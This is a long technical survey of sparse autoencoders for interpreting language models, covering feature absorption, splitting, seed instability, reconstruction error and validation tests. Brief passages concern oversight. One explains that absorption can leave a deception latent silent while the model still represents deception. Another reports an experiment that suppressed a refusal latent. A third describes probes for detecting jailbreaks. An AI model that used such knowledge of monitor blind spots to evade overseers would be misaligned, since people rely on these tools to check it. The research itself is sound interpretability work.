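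An invertible linear map requires equal dimensions, so superposition rules it out. Even with equal dimensions, identifying the variables "up to a linear transformation" doesn't determine which mixtures of them are the real ones, as with the two rotated features in two neurons. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and rely on sparse coding for the remaining step. Sparse coding needs sparse variables, but theorems of this type often assume dense ones. To check the result, they suggest assuming that true features are easier for people to interpret than mixtures. This would not help with the coloured shapes, since "red circle" is as easy to interpret as "red".

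Being able to choose the inputs may also help researchers. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu on functions that are sums of many responses, each depending on the input through a single direction. An algorithm that can query such a function at points of its choice recovers the directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions and the measurements are noisy. The result does not directly apply to features. A feed-forward block is already a function of this form, but its directions are the neurons' input weights, which anyone can read from the file. For the result to reveal features, the later layers would have to respond to each feature separately and add up the responses.

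### Features that are not single directions

The dictionary recovery results above all assume that a feature is one direction scaled by one number. Some variables do not fit this well. For example, Monday follows Sunday, so an arrangement of the days of the week that keeps neighbours together must form a loop. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to search for such structures in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

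They call a feature irreducible if it takes up several dimensions and cannot be split into smaller features that are either independent or never active together. A feature combining colour and shape would not qualify, because the two can vary independently. A point on a circle has two coordinates, but fixing one leaves at most two values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent, and they can be active together.

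A dictionary can still reproduce a circle of radius 1 on which every angle occurs, as might happen for the time of day. Three evenly spaced latents can reproduce any point exactly, with at most two active at once, at a penalty of up to 2. With seven latents the highest penalty is about 1.11, and with 100 it is about 1.0005. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, so the loss does not determine a correct number of them. The natural description has one variable, the angle, and no latent equals it. Someone reading a list of the seven latents would see seven unrelated entries unless they compared the directions and noticed the ring.

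Peng and colleagues defend single directions against this kind of evidence by showing that correlations between the strengths of ordinary features can produce curves. Suppose each season has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and its strength fades in and out over the year. The activations then move in a closed loop, although every feature is a single direction. In real models, Peng and colleagues found small sets of latents that trace out curved arrangements of dates and of colour codes. A loop in the activations is therefore compatible with both accounts. Finding out whether later layers use the angle or the individual strengths would distinguish them.

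Klindt and colleagues accept that a curved variable, such as an object's orientation, can't be fully linear, but they note that extensions of compressed sensing cover some curved sets. These extensions make decoding possible when the curve is known, but in a trained network the researcher would have to find the curve first.

### Whether there is a correct list

The circle raises the more radical possibility that a network has no correct number of features, and so no list for an autoencoder to find. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they found that two networks trained from different starting points gave similar latents, which they took as some evidence that features are real.

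The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) that being able to rebuild activations from latents does not make the latents their semantic parts. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be identical, and we could reassemble words from a stock of shared columns, but no column would be a part of a word's meaning. Grindrod grants that latents, unlike the columns, are often interpretable, and that this gives some support to treating them as semantic parts. But the largest dictionaries have tens of millions of entries, far more than there are words, and nothing forces the entries of a dictionary that large to be fundamental.

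Peng and colleagues have the best evidence that a true list of features exists. If it does, larger dictionaries should contain the common features found in smaller ones. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity, gave at most 15%.

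This agreement is evidence against the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they list the network's true features. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The cosine similarity between "red" and the "red circle" combination is 0.707, so the two could count as a match even if one dictionary contained "red" and the other "red circle". The training method could also produce agreement, because autoencoders of several sizes may all learn combinations wherever those have the lower loss.

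A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. A coarse dictionary with one latent for legal text may be right for sorting documents, while a finer one with separate latents for contracts and court rulings may be better for explaining why the network predicted "plaintiff". More than one dictionary could also meet the practical standards set by Bricken and colleagues: people should be able to say when a latent is active and what it does to later layers, and the latents together should account for much of the layer's effect on the output.

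Some dictionaries are still better than others. Suppose that blue squares were missing from the training data for the coloured shapes. The dictionary of colours and shapes codes a blue square correctly the first time it appears. The dictionary of combinations has entries only for the other three combinations, and the best non-negative sum of those entries leaves half the squared length of the blue square's activation vector unexplained. The dictionaries also predict different results from an intervention. If the network has a separate variable for colour, removing "red" from the activations should change its answers about the colour of both red circles and red squares, but not its answers about their shapes.

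## What sparse dictionaries recover from language models and what they miss

Sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to find the right directions, but they have produced many latents that people can interpret. The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 were trained on a one-layer transformer, and nobody knew then whether the method would work on a model in everyday use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

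One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include references to other bridges and monuments. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to interpret, so it shows that such latents exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

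A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a TopK dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. They also reduced the share of dead latents. Many latents in large dictionaries stop activating during training, and researchers call a latent dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens. In the three Claude dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder differently and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead.

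The best documented dictionaries of 2025 and 2026 are smaller, because researchers trained many of them for comparison. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries covering seven architectures, with up to about 65,000 latents each. One of the larger recent efforts, with 10 million latents across an 18-layer model, is a transcoder, which reproduces the outputs of feed-forward blocks instead of the activations.

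### How much a dictionary covers

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. A dictionary that always returned the average activation vector would explain 0%, and a perfect one would explain 100%. Each of the three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65%.

More latents help, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fitted formula for the unexplained share at a width of m latents:

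0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% at 16,384 latents, 25% at 131,072 and 22% at about a million. Extrapolating to larger dictionaries gives a lower limit of 18.6%. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results, so the pattern is not limited to Gemma.

A dictionary can explain much of the variance in its data and still miss most of the underlying directions. Shi and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular kinds explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the true directions had a close match among their latents. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data, so the other two methods failed to use information that was available.

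Directions that the network barely uses also contribute to variance. At one site in a language model, the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary still used 593 latents for it, while one trained to preserve the network's output instead of its activations used two.

A more relevant test is to put the reconstruction in place of the real activations, let the rest of the network run, and see how much worse it predicts text. Many papers report the result as the loss recovered:

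(L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the network's normal prediction loss, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. This measure is lenient because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small. The smallest, with only as many latents as the layer has dimensions (768), recovered 91.5% of the loss, while the largest, with 98,304, recovered 98.0%.

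The GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues found that with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, what the dictionary leaves out accounts for most of the compute used to train the model.

### Concepts without a latent

Counting the concepts that a dictionary misses requires a list of the concepts that the network has. No such list exists for a general language model, but the properties of a game board come close to one for a model trained on that game. Shi and colleagues summarise experiments on a transformer trained to predict moves from chess transcripts. Linear probes, which are linear readouts trained on labelled examples, recovered board properties from its activations with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 when the experimenters used only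 the single latent that best classified each property.

Predicting each property from every latent that reliably indicated it raised the score to 0.85. Much of the gap therefore came from properties that the dictionary had spread over several latents rather than lost. The rest came from information missing from those latents, because the probes show that the activations themselves hold nearly all the board information.

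For ordinary language, researchers can look for concepts that appear in a larger dictionary but not in a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary with 1,536 latents, but nothing similar in one with 768. When that latent was active, squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller dictionary but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information about the phrase, rather than just describing it more coarsely. In all, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

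Rare concepts are the hardest to capture, and the limit is mostly compute and data. A feature active once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used. They found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and doubles the work per token, so the total compute roughly triples. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

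Full access helps with this shortfall because a researcher can record as many activations as the budget allows and choose texts that mention a rare concept. A researcher who already has the concept in mind can also train a probe for it instead of using a dictionary, and probes did better than dictionaries on the chess model.

### Dark matter

Olah used "dark matter" for features too rare for any practical method to find. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used it for the measurable difference between an activation vector h and its reconstruction ĥ. They wanted to know whether larger dictionaries would eventually remove this error.

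They used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they fitted the linear map that best predicted the dictionary's reconstruction error from the activation vector h, using 150,000 vectors, and tested it on 97,000 others. Such a map should be able to detect a feature that the dictionary lacks. If a dictionary has no latent for cobalt, the error on a sentence about cobalt contains the cobalt direction, scaled by the feature's strength, and a linear readout of h can estimate that strength fairly well.

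The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over coordinates. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Among dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, wider ones had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, even when their widths differed by orders of magnitude. In other layers, nonlinear error decreased somewhat with width.

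Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. These modest differences are what we would expect if the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Even so, both parts worsened the network's predictions, each roughly in proportion to its size.

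The one-pass encoder makes avoidable errors, which may account for some of the variance that sparse dictionaries leave unexplained. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the learned directions and replacing the encoder with an iterative method. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a better encoder alone does not eliminate the error.

It is still unclear what causes the persistent error. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain something close to unstructured noise, on which error falls very slowly as the dictionary grows. In their fits, the error on random Gaussian data fell as the −0.04th power of the number of latents, so doubling the latents removed less than 3% of it. On GPT-2 activations, the exponent was −0.26, so doubling removed about 16% of the reducible error. Another possible cause is a dense part of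 the activation vector, with many components active at once, which a sparse sum of directions cannot describe efficiently.

Newer architectures have reduced the error without removing it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. With a little over 60 latents active per token, the original ReLU design left 16.7% of the variance unexplained and TopK left 10.8%. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, left 11.6% with 58 active. But the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied already used TopK and JumpReLU, so older designs alone don't explain the error that persisted in the middle layers.

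The linear error can probably shrink further with more latents, at a price. The nonlinear error is a deeper problem for the observability advantage, because the recordings are exact and wider dictionaries did not remove it. Reducing it may require a different assumption about how the network stores information. (Shi and colleagues add a caution about the linear part: being able to predict an error from the activations does not mean that it consists of interpretable features.)

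### Splitting

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues describe an example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

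This is called feature splitting, and it is not necessarily a fault. All three latents are easy to recognise, and someone who wants to detect base64 can add them up. Splitting is a bigger problem when the individual latents make no sense on their own. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where a property with only two values, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

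The change from ReLU to newer architectures seems to have made splitting worse. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU latents split more often than ReLU ones. More compute does not obviously help, since it usually goes into training a wider dictionary, and widening produces the splits. A researcher who sees a latent split still has to find out whether the network treats the pieces differently.

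### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent can look right on every example that activates it and still miss cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 represents the first letter of a word. One dictionary for its third layer had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But the latent did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly.

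A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent normally would.

Chanin and colleagues then switched off individual latents. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect. After they removed the S component from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a large effect. The model was using the S feature, but the latent labeled as that feature did not show it.

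Absorption results from the same preference for fewer active latents that favours "red circle" over "red" and "circle". Every "short" starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the failure with only four features, stored along perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million activations. It recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

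This experiment had fewer features than dimensions, so there was no superposition, and it had enough data. Absorption is therefore a fault of the inference method, and more recordings will not remove it. This matters for anyone who wants to use latents as alarms, because when a latent for deception is inactive, the model may still be representing deception through a more specific latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that average absorption rates reached about 35% across the dictionaries they measured and increased with width and sparsity, though the measurements covered only first-letter spelling. In SAEBench, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every architecture except Matryoshka.

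Matryoshka autoencoders have to reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, then from a longer list that includes them, and so on. This encourages general latents to stay active alongside specific ones, but it also imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary whether or not the network has one. In the artificial test, whose 3,200 directions had no hierarchy, Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the directions, compared with 99.9% for TopK.

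### Retraining from another seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the activations and the training method alone determined the features, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to make the overall similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% passed. Later studies and other models give a wide range of figures:

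| Model | Latents | Share that recur with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The first figure comes from Leask and colleagues, the second from Gerasimov and colleagues, and the other two from Paulo and Belrose. The rows differ in more than width, and the first two compare only decoder directions. But Paulo and Belrose saw the same decline when they changed only the number of latents in the Pythia dictionaries. Chance does not explain any of this agreement, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

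Some of the latents that fail to recur are interpretable. In one Pythia dictionary, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

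Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents were active less often, and losing most of them would probably matter little to people, because their descriptions tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing even large numbers of them damaged the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

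Extra data helped only up to a point. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Changing the architecture did more. The comparison below is between dictionaries that explained about the same share of variance, except for ReLU:

| Architecture | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
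| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU cut the share of unstable features by about two thirds compared with TopK, without reducing the variance explained. The older ReLU design was the most repeatable of the three but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The directions of individual unstable latents change with the seed, but together these latents occupy much the same part of the activation space across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features shared a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run recovered the plane but divided it up differently.

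If real unstable latents arise this way, the activations determine a region but not the axes within it. Repeated training can at least expose this limit on inference. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and trained briefly from there. The new dictionary was much more repeatable and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method takes several times the compute, and it selects for agreement between runs, which is not quite the same as selecting the variables the network uses.

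### The search for a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of units that do not divide further. The seed results count against uniqueness, and the missing "make sure" latent counts against completeness, at least for small dictionaries. Adding all the unmatched latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one also reduced the smaller one's squared error by about 10%.

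"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the original latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

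This is weaker evidence than the missing latents. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which left much of what distinguished one latent from another unexplained. Related features, such as "Christmas" and "December", may also have overlapping directions even when each is a separate variable. An Einstein direction that overlaps with the one for scientists could be a mixture created by the autoencoder or a genuine feature that the network stores near related ones. The meta-SAE used only the dictionary's weights, so its results could not distinguish these cases.

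Peng and colleagues found agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. That finding and these results can both be true if most dictionaries contain a core of common features, while rarer or finer features depend on the width, architecture and seed.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. A wider dictionary may include concepts that a narrower one lacks, but determining whether the network represents Einstein as one variable or several requires interventions on the network itself, not just a change in width.

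## Testing an inferred feature with controls and interventions

A latent is a guess about a variable inside the network, and full access makes the guess easy to test. How much a successful test proves depends on the claim. Showing that a layer contains information about whether a text is in French takes much less evidence than showing that the network uses a particular direction to choose the language of its answer.

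Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels:

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A given type of decoder can read the feature's value | The decoder's error stays below a stated limit |
| 3. Identification | The proposed direction is the feature's own direction | Comparison with known directions, or a proof that only one set fits |
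| 4. Substitution | The dictionary keeps what the later layers need | The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal use | The feature affects behaviour by the proposed route | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through that route |
| 6. Mechanism | The features explain the computation | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

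Passing one level does not guarantee passing the ones below it. The dictionary of colour-shape combinations reproduces every activation exactly, so it passes level 4, but it fails level 3 because its directions are wrong. Level 6 also requires an account of how features act on one another, and researchers study the weights to find one.

### Probes need a baseline

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the feature. In the chess experiments that Shi and colleagues summarise, a linear probe for castling rights (whether a player may still make a certain move with the king) scored 0.89 out of 1 on a transformer with random weights. That network had learned nothing about chess, so the probe must have used something simpler, perhaps how far the game had gone. The transcript shows this, and players lose the right to castle as a game goes on.

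The dictionaries had a similar problem. In an early layer they appeared to recover the board with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 once the experimenters ignored pieces on their starting squares.

### Descriptions that fit random directions

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this practice on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences with the highest values along a given direction. They found a pattern in 80% of cases when the direction was one of the model's own coordinates, in 82% when the direction was random, and in only 14% when the sentences themselves were picked at random.

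Sentences with high values along the same direction often lie close together in activation space, so they tend to resemble each other. Three collections of text led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of one coordinate. Testing a description on new text can expose that kind of error, but it cannot show whether the network uses the direction.

Language models can do this labelling too. One model writes a description of the latent, and another uses it to predict where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for these predictions can be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 latents from each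 autoencoder. The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models.

The scores did fall to near chance in a control that gave every token fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. This helps explain the result, because a network with random weights still turns each appearance of a word into similar activations, which a latent can respond to. One latent from an untrained network responded to "trainers", a response that is easy to describe but involves no learned computation.

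Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few.

The same control gave a much clearer result in chess. The dictionaries scored 0.48 with single latents and 0.85 with groups of latents on the trained transformer, but 0.11 and 0.01 on a transformer with random weights. A network with random weights does not compute where the pieces are, and the transcript does not supply this information directly because it lists only moves.

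### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they fixed the encoder's readout weights. In a third they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above. If the standard scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned the network's features, all three versions should score badly.

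The version with limited movement did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. With the JumpReLU architecture, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained autoencoder. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90%, and guessing would give 50%.

This version can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random starting value, so the limit still allows a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any direction.

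With the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell to 58%. The best single latent still identified concepts such as the topic of a news story with 70% accuracy, the same as in the trained dictionary. This accuracy depends only on when a latent is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. Fixing the encoder instead lowered the accuracy to 65%, and only about 30% of the latents in that version had description scores above 70%. Korznikov and colleagues add that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

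The causal test RAVEL exchanges latent values to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, roughly a third to a half of the trained dictionaries' improvement over doing nothing. Dictionaries whose directions could move only a limited amount during training matched the fully trained ones. In a deeper layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, all of these dictionaries scored near 0.5, so the test did not distinguish them there.

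Two other tests do separate trained directions from random ones. When a probe uses five latents instead of one, trained dictionaries outperform random ones by 3% to 8%. In a stricter test, researchers can edit only a few latents to change which name GPT-2 small predicts in a sentence. Shi and colleagues report that fixed random directions do much worse on this test.

### Data with known features

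On artificial data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 known directions, and TopK did far better than three other architectures. All the features in that test were equally common, so the researchers imitated the uneven frequencies in real networks with a second version in which some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%.

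Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for over 98%, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data without the rarer features. The recovery rate counts every feature equally, whether it appears once in 16 inputs or once in 300,000. The missing features may hardly matter for predicting ordinary text, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would be looking for the kind of feature that the dictionary misses.

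Known features also let researchers check the scores themselves. In a 2026 audit that Shi and colleagues describe, David Chanin built an ideal dictionary from 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a benchmark score for removing spurious correlations. A standard probing score was too lenient, giving more than 99% accuracy to dictionaries whose average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

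Some scores were also very noisy. Repeating the evaluation on the same dictionary changed probing scores by about 0.2%, but changed one score for isolating concepts by about 23%. A small difference between two dictionaries on that score is meaningless unless the evaluation is repeated many times.

### Latents that match but stay silent

A latent's direction can match a feature even if the latent is never active when the feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each and paired every feature with the latent whose direction was closest, ignoring sign. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone on 500 inputs and checked whether its paired latent became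 active.

The better autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents were never active. The worse one recovered 18, and three of those latents were never active. Several of the silent latents had a similarity above 0.999. (The figure of 77% in the abstract comes from an earlier run and counts every pair, in a dictionary where only about 11% of the features reached the 0.90 threshold.)

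All five cases have the same cause. The network had stored two features in opposite directions, and one latent, pointing in the first feature's direction, was the closest match for both. Its ReLU prevents negative values, so the latent responded only to the first feature. Removing the latent had no effect on the second feature, but forcing the latent to a negative value raised the second feature's output and changed little else.

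This is mostly a fault in how matches are counted. An autoencoder never produces negative strengths by itself, so a latent that points the wrong way should not count as recovering a feature. Checking only the closest latent could also miss a slightly less similar one that has the right sign and represents the second feature correctly. Absorption is a more serious source of silent latents, because there the training objective causes the missing activity.

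Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, using eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of these latents was never active. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models. Still, checking whether a latent is active takes one pass of the encoder, so there is little reason to skip it.

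### What steering shows

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or fixing the latent's strength, and observing the output. The effects can be large. Shi and colleagues describe a November 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. Adding harmful intent to the prompts lowered accuracy to 48%, and suppressing one latent linked to refusal brought it back up to 93%.

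This is good evidence that the latent's direction affects the model's answers to those prompts, but it does not show that the direction is one of the network's own variables. Suppose the network uses "red" and "circle" as separate variables, and a researcher steers with the combined direction (red + circle)/√2. At strength s, this adds s/√2 to the "red" variable, so the model starts to call things red and the experiment looks like a success. The researcher would notice the mixture only by measuring other effects, such as changes in the model's answers about shape.

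Strong steering can also push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Shi and colleagues report on a 2026 study of image generators that used latents to remove a concept from the picture. At typical strengths, 45% to 100% of the edited activations had abnormal sizes, and 43% to 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% for unedited models. The latents had still located the right parts of the image. When the researchers used one method's latents only to locate those parts, and then replaced the parts, the share of faulty images fell from 57% to 16%.

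### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An intervention can change the behaviour in the expected way through a pathway that does nothing on normal inputs. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. For example, suppose a layer's first number is 1 for sentences about cats and −1 for sentences about dogs, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number, but it is 0 on every normal input, so neither number carries the difference between cats and dogs to the output.

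A researcher proposes (1, 1)/√2 as the direction of the cat-or-dog variable. To test it, the researcher takes the activations for a cat sentence, (1, 0), and replaces their component along this direction with the component from a dog sentence, (−1, 0). The component changes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, so the new activations are

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, which the later layers have never received before. If a negative value there happens to make them output "dog", the output changes from "cat" to "dog" and the test appears to confirm the proposal. Deleting the direction has the same problem, since it gives (1/2, −1/2), which also activates the dormant pathway.

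Replacing the whole vector exposes the illusion, because it gives (−1, 0), the normal activations for a dog sentence, and the output does not change. When editing one direction has more effect than replacing the whole vector, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway. Editing the two numbers separately also helps, as does checking whether any normal input produces a second number near −1. Anyone with full access can run these checks.

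The effect of editing a feature can also be compared with the effect of editing the rest of the vector. In a 2026 study summarised by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues chose directions by how strongly they affected the probability of later words. A few of these directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's activation pattern. When the researchers swapped this part with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in only 5%. Some effect was likely, because the directions had been selected for their influence on the output. But the contrast is further evidence that the variance a direction captures is a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

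### Dictionaries against simple probes

If dictionaries find the variables that a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. For example, a probe limited to a few meaningful latents might avoid the accidental correlations that cause errors in an ordinary probe. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others.

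An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single latent could not fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

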